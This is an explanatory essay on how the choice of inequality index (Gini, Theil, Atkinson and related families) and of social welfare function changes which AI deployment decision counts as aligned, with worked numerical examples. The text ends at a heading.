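# How the choice of inequality index changes which AI decision counts as aligned

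## What it means for an AI decision to match a view about fair distribution

An inequality index is a number that measures how unevenly a group of people share something. Economists developed the first ones for incomes in the early twentieth century, and statistical offices still publish the best known, the Gini index. The same calculations work for anything else people can have more or less of, including the benefits they get from an AI system, such as correct diagnoses or useful answers. A developer choosing between two versions of a system will often find that one does more good in total while the other spreads the good more evenly. The developer then needs a rule for comparing the two distributions, and the rules that economists and philosophers defend do not all lead to the same choice.

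### How an objective comes to contain a distributive value

Most AI objectives already contain a view about fair distribution, usually without anyone having chosen it, because most objectives are averages. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026) make this point in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* with a simple objective, the accuracy of a classifier. Accuracy is the average of a score that is 1 for each person the classifier gets right and 0 for each person it gets wrong. An economist would read it as a judgement that correct predictions are the benefit and that everyone's benefit has equal weight. A classifier that is right nine times in ten about everybody has an accuracy of 90 per cent, and so does one that is always right about nine-tenths of the population and always wrong about the rest. Treating the two as equally good is a view about distribution that is not obviously attractive.

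Their example is a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass an exit exam if they received extra help. Maximising accuracy there means maximising the number of successes. The calculation leaves out who gets the help and how much each student gains from passing.

The rule is harder to see in language models. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a system's decisions affect more than one person, aligning it becomes a problem of social choice, which means combining conflicting preferences. According to the paper, standard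 RLHF largely sidesteps this problem by pooling everyone's comparisons.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) examines how pooling combines users' preferences, and compares the result with the population's average utility. The pooled reward model can fail to match that average because the fitting procedure gives extra weight to users who are nearly indifferent and discounts users with strong preferences. The paper shows this with two types of user. Suppose, for example, that 70 per cent of users mildly prefer a new option to the status quo (a utility of 1 against 0) and 30 per cent strongly dislike it (a utility of −10). The average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so a rule that averages utilities rejects the option. In the standard model of noisy choice, however, a mild preference of that size wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and 73 per cent of 70 per cent is a little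 over half. The pooled data therefore favour the option by about 51 to 49, and the reward model ranks it above the status quo. Making the minority's loss larger does not change this result. In simulations with artificial personas calibrated to real users, the standard method disagreed with the population's average preference in 12 per cent of cases, against 8 per cent for the paper's replacement method.

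So there are two layers here: the developer may intend an average, and the training may deliver a differently weighted one.

Averaging has a serious defence in a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, which both of these papers on preference learning invoke. If society's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. But the theorem does not supply the weights, and it concerns utilities rather than pounds, minutes saved or correct answers. If a person's tenth pound does less for them than their first, a sum of utilities already favours spreading the pounds across people. A developer who averages some raw benefit can cite Harsanyi only by arguing that the benefit is itself utility, and few objectives come with that argument.

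Developers can also deliberately build a view about fair distribution into an AI's training. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive training objectives that maximise total welfare while limiting harm to any individual or group. Protecting the worst-off person is a special case of these objectives.

### "Aligned" as a relative term

A decision is aligned with a stated distributive value if it ranks first among the available options under that value. Suppose a system can give two users 10 units of benefit each, or give one user 4 and the other 18. The second option has a higher average benefit, 11 instead of 10, but leaves the worse-off user with 4 instead of 10. Choosing it is therefore aligned with maximizing the average and misaligned with concern for the worse-off, even though the system is the same in both cases.

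In this sense, "the system is aligned" is incomplete unless we say which view of fair distribution it is aligned with, just as "Anna is taller" is incomplete unless we say who she is taller than. A decision can be perfectly aligned with a bad view. Whether a decision is aligned also depends on the available options. If an engineer finds a third option that gives both users 12, neither of the earlier decisions is aligned with either rule any longer.

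### The basic terms

The vocabulary comes from welfare economics, and *Inequality* (Cowell, 2006) sets out most of it. For example, suppose an AI tutor saves one student 4 hours a month and another 16.

The *outcome vector* lists the benefit that a policy gives to each person or group. Here it is (4, 16).

An *inequality index* measures how unequal the vector is with a single number, regardless of the vector's total, with zero meaning perfect equality. The coefficient of variation is easy to compute. It is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which here is 6/10 = 0.6. If the tutor doubled everyone's savings, to (8, 32), the index would still be 0.6.

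A *social welfare function* scores the whole vector, so both the amount of benefit and its distribution can count. The total is one such function and gives 20. The benefit of the worst-off student is another and gives 4. As Creedy (2021) points out in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, the name is slightly misleading, because the function represents how some judge evaluates the distribution and need not measure how well anyone's life is going.

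The *principle of transfers* holds that moving benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person, without swapping their places, reduces inequality. Shifting 3 hours between the students gives (7, 13), and the coefficient of variation falls from 0.6 to 0.3. (Shifting 12 hours would only make them trade places.) Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, used the principle to reject a measure that statisticians liked, the average distance from the mean. Take incomes of 2, 4, 12 and 22. The mean is 10 and the average distance from it is 7. If one unit moves from the person with 4 to the person with 2, the average distance is still 7, because one person moves as much closer to the mean as the other moves away. Dalton's example was an old-age pension financed by a tax on people just below the mean, which would leave the measure unchanged. Not everyone accepts the principle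 in every case. Creedy mentions a transfer from the richest person to the next richest, which leaves two people further ahead of everyone else and may not strike an observer as equalising.

The *Lorenz curve* shows the share of the total that the worst-off x per cent hold, for every x. The worse-off of the two students, who makes up the bottom half, has 20 per cent of the hours at (4, 16) and 35 per cent at (7, 13), compared with 50 per cent under equality. The *generalised* Lorenz curve uses amounts instead of shares, adding up benefits from the bottom and dividing by the total number of people. For (4, 16), its height is 2 at the halfway point and 10, the mean, at the end. Doubling everyone's hours doubles the height of the generalised curve but does not change the ordinary one.

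The *equally distributed equivalent* is the amount of benefit that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. It depends on who is judging. If one student gets 4 hours and another gets 16, the equivalent is 10 hours each for a judge who cares only about the total, and 4 for a judge who cares only about the worst-off student. For a judge who adds up the logarithms of the hours, so that each doubling counts the same, it is 8, because 8 × 8 = 4 × 16. The mean minus the equivalent is how much the judge would give up per person to have the benefit shared equally.

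### Measuring inequality and ranking policies are separate jobs

An inequality index is designed to measure how unequal a distribution is, regardless of how much people have, but people often use it as a social welfare function. Any index gives the distribution (5, 5) a value of zero and (10, 12) a value above zero, which is correct as a measure of inequality. It would be strange to choose a policy that produces (5, 5) for that reason, since both people have at least twice as much under (10, 12). A developer who makes reducing the index the objective runs into this problem.

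Cowell's figures for household incomes in the United States show how measuring inequality differs from judging a distribution. Between 1974 and 2004, the mean rose from $43,875 to $60,528, in 2004 dollars. Average income rose by 10.1 per cent for the poorest fifth and by 58.6 per cent for the richest fifth. The poorest fifth therefore had more money but a smaller share of the total, down from 4.3 per cent to about 3.4. The Gini index rose from 0.395 to 0.466, so incomes were clearly more unequal in 2004. But the index cannot settle whether the distribution was worse, and someone who thinks all five groups were better off can accept every one of these figures.

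Rosenfeld and Xu make a similar criticism of the literature on fairness in machine learning. They argue that a fairness constraint can equalise benefits across groups but cannot account for how much benefit there is, so a policymaker can decide little beyond what to equalise.

### Turning an index into a welfare function

There is a standard way to give an index the second job. Multiply the mean benefit by one minus the index:

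welfare = mean × (1 − I)

Creedy calls this an abbreviated welfare function because it takes only the mean and I, while the full function takes the whole vector. With the Gini index as I, it gives about $26,500 for the American incomes in 1974 and $32,300 in 2004, so by this rule the growth in the mean more than made up for the growth in inequality.

The formula is exact when the index is defined as the proportion by which a social welfare function's equally distributed equivalent falls short of the mean. With the logarithmic judge above, the tutor's vector has a mean of 10 hours and an equally distributed equivalent of 8, so its index is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2. The formula then gives 10 × (1 − 0.2) = 8, which is the equally distributed equivalent. This result is in the same unit as the benefit, and it means that the policy is as good as everyone getting 8 hours.

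Multiplying the mean by 1 − I also commits anyone who uses the formula to a fixed rate of exchange between the mean and equality, whether or not they have thought about it. A small percentage rise in the mean offsets a fall of about the same percentage in equality, measured as 1 − I. Creedy gives the example of an index that rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and finds that the mean would have to rise by 6.67 per cent to compensate. That figure uses the approximation for small changes; the exact rise is 0.75/0.70 − 1, or a little over 7 per cent.

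Multiplying the mean by one minus the index needs more care with other indices. Some, such as the Theil index, can exceed one, which makes the result negative. With others, such as the coefficient of variation, the formula breaks a condition that Cowell calls monotonicity, which requires welfare to rise when someone gains and nobody loses. If three people have 10 each, the mean is 10 and the index is zero, so the formula gives 10. If one of them then rises to 22, the mean becomes 14, but the index becomes 0.40 and the result drops to 8.3. A system trained on that score would learn to reject a change that benefits one person and harms nobody.

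Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained an AI system on a product of this type. In *The AI Economist*, they built a simulated economy in which AI agents gather resources, trade and build houses while an AI planner sets their income taxes. One of the planner's two objectives was total income multiplied by "equality", defined as one minus an adjusted Gini index. The adjustment multiplies the Gini by N/(N − 1), where N is the number of agents, so that equality is zero when one agent owns everything.

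Adjusting the Gini index changes the value that the objective expresses. Suppose the score is equality times productivity and four agents have 1 coin each, for a score of 4. If one of them gets 4 more coins, for (1, 1, 1, 5), the total doubles to 8 but equality falls to 0.5, so the score is still 4. Under the adjusted index, extra income for the richest agent adds nothing to the score. With the ordinary Gini, the same change would have raised the score from 4 to 5. Both positions are defensible, but the phrase "equality times productivity" doesn't specify which one the planner was given. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls the system's advantage over standard tax formulas suggestive rather than decisive, partly because the ranking depends on the welfare function chosen.

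### Dalton's demand and Atkinson's method

The argument that an inequality measure contains a value judgement is more than a century old. Dalton compared incomes with rainfall. A farmer minds uneven rain because it reduces the crop, and an economist should mind uneven incomes because they reduce welfare. He therefore defined inequality as the total welfare that an equal distribution would yield, divided by the total that the actual distribution yields. The measure then depends on the assumed relation between income and welfare, and no single measure is appropriate for every relation. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini replied in 1921 that the Italian methods were meant to estimate the inequality of incomes and had nothing to do with welfare. The profession followed Gini, and Hauser (2023), in *Welfare, state, and values*, counts almost five decades in which Dalton's approach was neglected.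 The neglect ended when Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, turned Dalton's demand into a usable method, which is to state the social welfare function, compute the equally distributed equivalent, and report its shortfall from the mean. Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas the year before.

Atkinson changed Dalton's formula so that adding a constant to everyone's welfare score no longer affects measured inequality. Take incomes of 4 and 16, and let welfare be the natural logarithm of income. Average welfare would be 2.30 under equal sharing and is 2.08 under the actual distribution, so Dalton's ratio is 1.11. Adding 1 to everyone's welfare score alters no comparison between distributions, yet the ratio falls to 1.07. Atkinson's index is 0.2 in both cases because it uses a ratio of incomes, not of welfare scores. Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues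 (2017), in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*, point out a second difference. Dalton's social welfare was a sum of individual utilities, while Atkinson's was a function of the incomes themselves that expressed the preferences of the person judging them, so someone who is not a utilitarian can also use it.

Atkinson also showed that the ranking of countries by inequality changes considerably depending on how strongly the judge dislikes inequality. Fifty years later, Creedy finds that people still use the Gini index throughout public debate and almost never mention the judgements built into it.

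### Four policies for one assistant

Suppose a developer can deploy an assistant in four ways. The assistant serves five user groups of equal size, and the developer has measured the benefit to each group on a common scale. The columns run from the worst-off group to the best-off. It doesn't matter which group is in which position, and the figures leave out differences within each group.

| Policy | Worst-off | Second | Third | Fourth | Best-off | Mean |
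|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| B | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 14 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Decisions A and B distribute the same total. A gives four groups equal amounts and the fifth far less. B raises the lowest amount and puts one group far ahead, which leaves less for the three ranks in between. C has the largest total and the widest gap between top and bottom. D gives every group the same amount, which is slightly less than the lowest amount under B.

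Which of the four is best? It is worth settling on an answer, and on the reason for it, before computing anything.

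## The Gini and Theil indices

Policies A and B in the table above give the five groups the same average benefit, so they differ only in how they distribute it. The Gini index is lower for A, and the Theil index is lower for B. A developer who has promised to deploy the more equal policy could therefore deploy either and cite a standard index in support.

### Computing the two indices by hand

The Gini index is half the average gap between two people, divided by the mean:

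G = Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

Here xᵢ is the benefit of group i, n is the number of groups and μ is the mean benefit. The sum runs over all ordered pairs, so each gap is counted twice. Under policy A, four groups receive equal benefits and the fifth receives 10 units less. The four gaps add up to 40, or 80 when counted twice, so the index is 80/(2 × 25 × 10) = 0.16. Under policy B, four groups receive equal benefits and the fifth receives 12.5 units more. The doubled gaps add up to 100, so the index is 0.20.

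The Theil index, which the econometrician Henri Theil adapted from information theory in the 1960s, first turns each benefit into a multiple of the mean, r = x/μ. It then averages r × ln r:

T = (1/n) Σ rᵢ ln rᵢ

Under A, one group has 0.2 times the mean and four have 1.2 times the mean. Since 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.3219 and 1.2 × ln 1.2 = 0.2188, the Theil index is (−0.3219 + 4 × 0.2188)/5 = 0.111. Under B, four groups have 0.75 times the mean and one has twice the mean, so the index is (4 × −0.2158 + 1.3863)/5 = 0.105.

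| Policy | Mean | Gini | Theil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.160 | 0.111 |
| B | 10 | 0.200 | 0.105 |
| C | 14 | 0.297 | 0.145 |
| D | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Only the order within a column matters. With five groups, the Gini index cannot exceed 0.8, while the Theil index can reach ln 5, or about 1.61, so comparing B's Gini value with its Theil value is meaningless. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), which puts many fairness measures into one notation, gives an example of an outcome that is somewhat fairer by another measure than by the Gini index. Such a difference in level doesn't change a decision by itself, but the Gini and Theil indices rank A and B in opposite orders.

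### Why they disagree

The reason lies in how each index responds to a small transfer. Suppose δ units of benefit move from the group at rank j to a worse-off group at rank i, counting ranks from the bottom, and nobody changes places. Then:

- the Gini index falls by 2δ(j − i)/(n²μ)
- the Theil index falls by about δ ln(xⱼ/xᵢ)/(nμ)

The effect of a small transfer on the Gini index depends on how many ranks separate the giver and the receiver, not on how much each has. The same small transfer between neighbouring groups lowers the index by the same amount whether the groups have 11 and 10 units or 20 and 2. The effect on the Theil index depends instead on the ratio of the giver's benefits to the receiver's.

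Both policies can be reached from perfect equality, with 10 units for every group, through transfers that increase inequality. Policy A takes 8 units from one group and shares them equally among the other four. Policy B takes 2.5 units from each of four groups and gives all 10 to the fifth. In both cases, each unit moves up 2.5 ranks on average, adding 0.02 to the Gini index. The index is therefore 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B, making B more unequal by this measure because more benefit has moved.

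Each unit adds 0.02 times the logarithm of the ratio between the groups to the Theil index. The first unit adds almost nothing, because everyone is still nearly equal, and later units add more. Under A, the ratio climbs to 6 and the rate reaches 0.036 per unit. Under B, the ratio stops at 2.67 and the rate never exceeds 0.020. A's eight units therefore add more in total than B's ten, so A is more unequal by the Theil index because one group has fallen so far behind the others proportionally.

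Neither index is wrong. Choosing between them means deciding whether the amount of misplaced benefit matters more than the proportional gaps it leaves between people.

### What rank dependence commits a developer to

Creedy and Subramanian (2022), in *Exploring A New Class of Inequality Measures and Associated Value Judgements*, trace a simple interpretation of the Gini index as a view about welfare to the economist Amartya Sen. If we draw two people at random, allowing the same person twice, and score the pair by the benefit of whoever has less, the average score over all pairs is the mean benefit multiplied by one minus the Gini index. With three people, the worst-off person sets the score in five of the nine possible draws, the middle person in three and the best-off in one, so the Gini welfare function gives them weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.

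Because these weights depend on rank, a decision can be reversed by how well off someone is, even if the decision does not affect that person. Suppose an assistant serves three users, and a developer chooses between two settings that affect only two of them. One setting gives those two (4, 12) and the other gives them (6, 8).

- If the third user has 20, the first setting scores 5 × 4 + 3 × 12 + 20 = 76 and the second scores 5 × 6 + 3 × 8 + 20 = 74, so (4, 12) wins.
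- If the third user has 1, the first setting scores 5 × 1 + 3 × 4 + 12 = 29 and the second scores 5 × 1 + 3 × 6 + 8 = 31, so (6, 8) wins.

The third user gets the same benefit under either setting. But when that user is at the bottom, the other two move up a rank and their weights drop from 5 and 3 to 3 and 1. The lower one's benefit then counts three times as much as the higher one's, instead of 1.67 times. This cannot happen with a welfare function that adds up a separate score for each person, because the third user's score cancels out when the two settings are compared. For example, the judge who adds logarithms is indifferent between the settings whatever the third user has, since 4 × 12 = 6 × 8.

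Some people will find this reversal absurd, and others will accept it. If the strength of a person's claim depends on how many people are worse off than they are, then adding a third person at the bottom weakens the claims of the other two. A developer who uses Gini welfare should hold a view like this and expect the choice to depend on whom the calculation includes.

Rank dependence also determines how much of a transfer can be lost before Gini welfare falls. Economists picture the benefit being carried from one person to another in a leaky bucket and ask how large a leak they would tolerate. Creedy and Subramanian point out that with any Gini measure, the tolerable leak depends only on the ranks of the two people. Under policy C, the best-off group has 28 units and the next has 16, with weights of 1 and 3. Taking 3 units from the first and delivering only 1 to the second leaves Gini welfare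 unchanged at 9.84, even though two-thirds of the transfer is lost and the recipient was already the second-best-off of five. The tolerable leak would be the same if the second group had 23 units instead of 16.

Economists have generalised the index so that the strength of the rank weighting can vary. In the *extended Gini*, the weight on the person at rank i from the bottom is

wᵢ = ((n − i + 1)/n)^η − ((n − i)/n)^η

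When η = 1, everyone has the same weight, so welfare is the mean. Setting η = 2 gives the ordinary Gini welfare function, and as η grows, the weight shifts toward the worst-off until they have nearly all of it. When η is a whole number, it is the number of people in each random draw. The index is again the proportion by which welfare falls short of the mean.

Raising η to 3 gives an index of 0.288 for A and 0.240 for B, which reverses the ordinary Gini's ranking. The order changes at about η = 2.5. So A ranks as more equal under the ordinary Gini because of the particular rank weights it uses.

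The ordinary Gini is a moderate member of this family. Fan, Qi and Xu (2026), in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*, simulated a treatment for a population of one million and chose who should receive it under several objectives. Outcomes were most spread out when they maximised the mean, less so when they maximised Gini welfare, and least when they maximised the average outcome of the worst-off tenth.

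### Do people judge inequality as the Gini index does?

Aymeric and Magdalou (2024) surveyed 1,028 people, a sample designed to represent the French population. Each respondent compared 44 pairs of income distributions and marked which was less unequal. Every distribution had five people, and both distributions in a pair had the same total income. In 40 of the pairs, the second distribution came from the first by moving €1,000 from a richer person to a poorer one. In the other four, included as checks, the second distribution was perfectly equal.

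Only 448 respondents passed all four checks. Their answers to the 40 real questions were as follows.

| Transfer | Reduces inequality | Equivalent or undecided | Does not reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 67% | 25% | 8% |
| Among the middle three | 39% | 42% | 18% |
| All transfers | 52% | 34% | 14% |

An answer in the third column means that the respondent judged the original distribution less unequal. In the full sample, respondents accepted the principle of transfers in 38 per cent of answers.

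Both the Gini and Theil indices satisfy that principle, so these figures count against both. The paper gives a plausible reason why people resist the principle. If incomes are 1, 2, 5 and 6, and one unit moves from the person with 5 to the person with 2, those two become closer, but the poorest person falls behind a former near-equal and the richest gives up nothing. Still, outright rejection was less common than the paper's abstract suggests, because its figure of up to 60 per cent includes people who called the two distributions equivalent or could not decide.

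Aymeric and Magdalou then estimated the welfare function that best fitted each of the 448 respondents. For about 70 per cent of them, an extended Gini function fitted better than one that adds up a score for each income. The median value of η was 2.04 or 2.23, depending on the estimation method, which is close to the value of 2 that gives the ordinary Gini.

Respondents varied widely around the median, however. A quarter had η values below about 1.4, and another quarter had values above 5. When the researchers estimated each weight separately, without assuming a formula, only 10 to 36 per cent of respondents had weights that fell steadily from the poorest person to the richest, as the Gini's do. So although the Gini index describes the median respondent well, it describes most respondents badly. The median respondent's η is below 2.5, which favours policy A, but at least a quarter of respondents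 have values that favour policy B.

This is decent evidence that the Gini index is not an odd choice. It is weaker evidence about AI policies, because the respondents judged incomes and never had to say how much total benefit they would give up for more equality.

### The family that Theil belongs to

The Theil index is one member of the *generalised entropy* family, which has a parameter α:

GE(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(xᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

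The formula would divide by zero at α = 1 and α = 0, but it has a limit at each. The limit at 1 is the Theil index, and the limit at 0 is the mean log deviation, which is the average of −ln(x/μ). At α = 2 the formula gives half the square of the coefficient of variation.

The parameter sets where in the distribution a transfer counts most. Compare moving a small amount from someone with 2 units to someone with 1, and moving the same amount from someone with 12 to someone with 11. At α = 2, the two transfers reduce the index equally, because only the difference in units matters. At α = 1, the transfer at the bottom counts 8 times as much, and at α = 0 it counts 66 times as much. (For values below 1, the family orders distributions exactly as the Atkinson index does.)

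| α | A | B | More equal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.176 | 0.092 | B |
| 1 (Theil) | 0.111 | 0.105 | B |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.125 | A |

The order flips at about α = 1.10, so the Theil index (α = 1) only just favours B. Researchers who use this family to measure fairness in machine learning do not all use the same member. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) adopts α = 2, though it describes the result as half the coefficient of variation when it is half the square of that coefficient. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) presents the family, with Theil as a special case, as a way to decide which algorithm is fairest to individuals. An auditor using α = 2 and another using the Theil index could reach opposite conclusions about policies A and B.

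When α is zero or negative, the index becomes infinite if even one person receives no benefit. Many AI systems leave some people with nothing, so auditors of those systems need a positive α or a different way of scoring benefits.

### Splitting inequality within and between groups

What auditors gain from this family is an exact split. For any division of the population into groups, the Theil index equals

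T = Σ s_g T_g + Σ s_g ln(μ_g/μ)

where s_g is group g's share of the total benefit, T_g is the Theil index inside the group and μ_g is the group's mean. The first sum is inequality within groups. The second is inequality between groups, which is the inequality that would remain if everyone received their group's average. The rest of the family splits in the same way with different weights. The Gini index does not, because it weights people by their rank in the whole population, and when groups overlap that rank does not follow from a person's rank inside a group.

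Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, brought this split into machine learning. They score a decision as 1 if the person gets the outcome they deserve, 2 if they get a favourable outcome they do not deserve, and 0 if they miss a favourable outcome they do deserve. They then compute the index with α = 2. One of their examples has two classifiers that decide about the same ten people, who belong to three groups. Splitting the totals they report gives this:

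| Classifier | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Between | Within | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0, 2 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second classifier makes six mistakes about ten people, while the first makes four. But the second classifier's mistakes happen to cancel out within each group, so every group has an average benefit of exactly 1. An auditor who compares only group averages would find nothing wrong with it and would prefer it to the first. With the split, the auditor can see both the equal group averages and the mistakes within groups.

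Speicher and colleagues also prove a general result about this conflict. If one classifier has the lowest total unfairness among those that meet some accuracy requirement, any other with lower between-group unfairness must have higher within-group unfairness, and the increase must be larger than the decrease because the total can't fall below the minimum. Few deployed systems start from that minimum, so the result does not imply that every group-fairness constraint makes a deployed system worse overall.

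The researchers tested whether this happens in practice using records of 5,786 criminal defendants from the COMPAS dataset, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. They applied an existing method that equalises false negative rates between white and non-white defendants, and tightened its constraint step by step. Within-group unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously. Over part of the range, total unfairness also rose, so the constraint made outcomes more unequal overall while it closed the gap between groups.

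In the same data, with groups defined by race and gender, between-group unfairness never exceeded about 0.01, while total unfairness reached nearly 0.6. These figures don't show that group disparities are unimportant. The classifiers were right only about two-thirds of the time, and most of the variation caused by their errors falls within any large group. The between-group part also never shrinks as an auditor subdivides the groups, and it accounts for all the inequality once each person is a group of one, so a small share may just mean that the groups are few and large. A law against discrimination may also cover the gap between groups whatever fraction of the total it makes up, as Speicher and colleagues acknowledge.

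### Shares or amounts

Like the coefficient of variation, the Gini and Theil indices are *relative* measures, so they stay the same when the AI tutor doubles both students' savings. But the gap between the students doubles from 12 hours to 24. Whether inequality has increased therefore depends on whether one measures it by shares or by amounts.

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin compares a society where some people are at level 2,000 and others at 1,000 with one where they are at 20 and 10. The first is better all things considered, but he thinks it hard to deny that it is also more unequal, because its gap is 1,000 rather than 10. The Gini and Theil indices are the same for both societies.

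The simplest absolute measure is the Gini index multiplied by the mean, which equals half the average gap between people's benefits. Kolm derived an alternative from a welfare function that scores each benefit x as 1 − e^(−κx), where κ sets the aversion to inequality. Inequality is the mean minus the equally distributed equivalent. With κ = 0.1, the distribution (10, 20) has an equivalent of 13.8, which is 1.2 below its mean. Adding 10 to each person's benefit gives (20, 30), with an equivalent of 23.8, again 1.2 below the mean. Equal additions therefore leave this measure unchanged, whereas they lower relative measures. Creedy and Subramanian note that economists have given the absolute version little attention.

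The choice between a relative and an absolute index can affect an audit. Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers that serve a group with 70 per cent of the relevant people and another with 30 per cent. The first classifier has false positive rates of 0.8 for the larger group and 0.6 for the smaller, and the second reverses them. The gap is 20 percentage points in both cases, but between-group inequality is 0.06 for the first classifier and 0.04 for the second. They attribute this to group size, which affects the index here only through the mean benefit. The second classifier gives fewer people a false positive, so the mean benefit is higher and the same gap is a smaller fraction of it. An absolute measure such as the between-group variance is the same for both classifiers.

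### Levelling down

A developer who minimises either index will choose policy D, where every group has 7 units and both indices are zero, even though every group would have more under B, at least 7.5 units. The earlier comparison of (5, 5) with (10, 12) had the same problem.

Fairness constraints in machine learning can produce real cases of this. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that the field has adopted strict egalitarianism by default, and that enforcing group fairness has created avoidable harm for everyone involved. For example, if a diagnostic system is less accurate for one group, a developer can satisfy an equal-accuracy constraint by making it less accurate for the other.

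Philosophers have used the problem to argue against valuing equality for its own sake. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it by any means must be an improvement in at least one respect. In a world where half the population is blind, blinding everyone else would make people more equal. According to the *levelling-down objection*, this would not be an improvement in any respect because it would benefit nobody, so equality has no value in itself.

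Temkin defends equality by attacking the principle behind the objection, that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect if it is worse for nobody. The essay calls this principle the Slogan. Temkin's counterexample compares two afterlives. In the first, saints do well and sinners do badly. In the second, the saints do just as well, but the sinners do even better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet many people think there is something bad about it because the sinners do not deserve to do better than the saints. If they are right, the Slogan is false and the objection needs some other support. Temkin accepts that universal blindness would be better in one respect but denies that anyone should bring it about, because equality matters to some extent but is not all that matters.

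Parfit (2012) replies that egalitarians do not escape the objection by reaching the right verdict all things considered. A moral theory also makes claims about which facts can make an outcome better, and it is a reason to reject the theory if those claims are implausible. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* defends the Slogan, arguing that values such as freedom and rights can be explained by what is good or bad for people, while equality of outcome cannot. Temkin's afterlife example seems to show that the Slogan is not obvious, but it does not show that equality is one of the exceptions, and someone can believe in desert without believing in equality.

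A developer can reject D without settling this, because both sides agree that B is better overall. They disagree about whether D's equality counts in its favour, and so about whether the objective should include an inequality index.

Those who think it does usually remedy this by multiplying the mean by one minus the index. With the Gini index, this gives 9.84 for C, 8.4 for A, 8.0 for B and 7 for D. Levelling down always lowers this product, because the product is a weighted average in which every person's weight is positive.

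When the score is the mean benefit multiplied by one minus the Theil index, a gain to one person can lower it even if nobody else loses, as with the coefficient of variation. This happens when that person already has more than about 2.72 times the mean. If four people have 1 unit each and a fifth has 6, the score is 1.24. If the fifth person's benefit rises to 12 and nobody else's changes, the score falls to 0.96.

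## The Atkinson index and prioritarian welfare

Atkinson's method measures inequality by how far the equally distributed equivalent falls short of the mean. The Atkinson index applies this method to one family of welfare functions, in which a single number, ε, sets how averse the judge is to inequality.

### From a welfare function to an index

Suppose the judge gives each person's benefit x a score u(x) and averages the scores. If u is concave, so that each extra unit adds less to the score than the unit before, the average rises whenever a unit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. The equally distributed equivalent, written ξ here, is the benefit whose score equals the average score:

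u(ξ) = (1/n) Σ u(xᵢ)

Any concave u produces an index in this way, namely 1 − ξ/μ. If the index must also stay the same when everyone's benefit grows in the same proportion, only one family of functions remains:

u(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε), or ln x when ε = 1

Solving for ξ gives the Atkinson index:

ξ = [(1/n) Σ xᵢ^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

A(ε) = 1 − ξ/μ

With ε = 0 the score is the benefit itself, so ξ equals the mean and the index is zero for every distribution. With ε = 1 the judge adds up the logarithms of the benefits, and ξ is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of all n benefits. For policy B the product is 7.5 × 7.5 × 7.5 × 7.5 × 20 = 63,281, and its fifth root is 9.13. For policy C the product is 6 × 8 × 12 × 16 × 28 = 258,048, and its fifth root is 12.09.

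| Policy | Mean | ξ at ε = 1 | Mean minus ξ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8.39 | 1.61 | 0.161 |
| B | 10 | 9.13 | 0.87 | 0.087 |
| C | 14 | 12.09 | 1.91 | 0.137 |
| D | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

### Why the index favours B and the welfare function favours C

B has a lower Atkinson index than C, but C has a higher equally distributed equivalent. Both columns are calculated for the same judge, using the same ε.

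The index expresses the loss from inequality as a percentage of each policy's own mean. The judge deducts 8.7 per cent from the average benefit under B and 13.7 per cent under C. But C's mean is 40 per cent higher than B's, and the fraction left after the deduction is only about 5 per cent lower, so the judge still prefers C. If C's benefits all shrank in proportion, its mean would have to fall from 14 to about 10.6 before the judge became indifferent.

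A developer who adopts Atkinson's judge and then minimises Atkinson's index will therefore pick a policy that the judge ranks lower.

When two policies have the same mean, the Atkinson index and prioritarian welfare rank them the same way. A and B both average 10, and B has the lower Atkinson index and the higher welfare at every ε above zero. A developer who chose A for its lower Gini index could not justify that choice with the Atkinson index at any of these values.

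In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018) apply these welfare functions to machine learning and give a similar example with five people. One model gives each of them a benefit of 0.8, and another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. Anyone minimising inequality must choose the first model, although four people gain under the second and the fifth loses only 0.02. The welfare function ranks the second model higher unless ε is above about 60. The paper proposes requiring a minimum level of welfare when training models, which is easier to optimise than a cap on inequality. In its experiments, this requirement often kept inequality down as well.

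### What a value of ε commits a judge to

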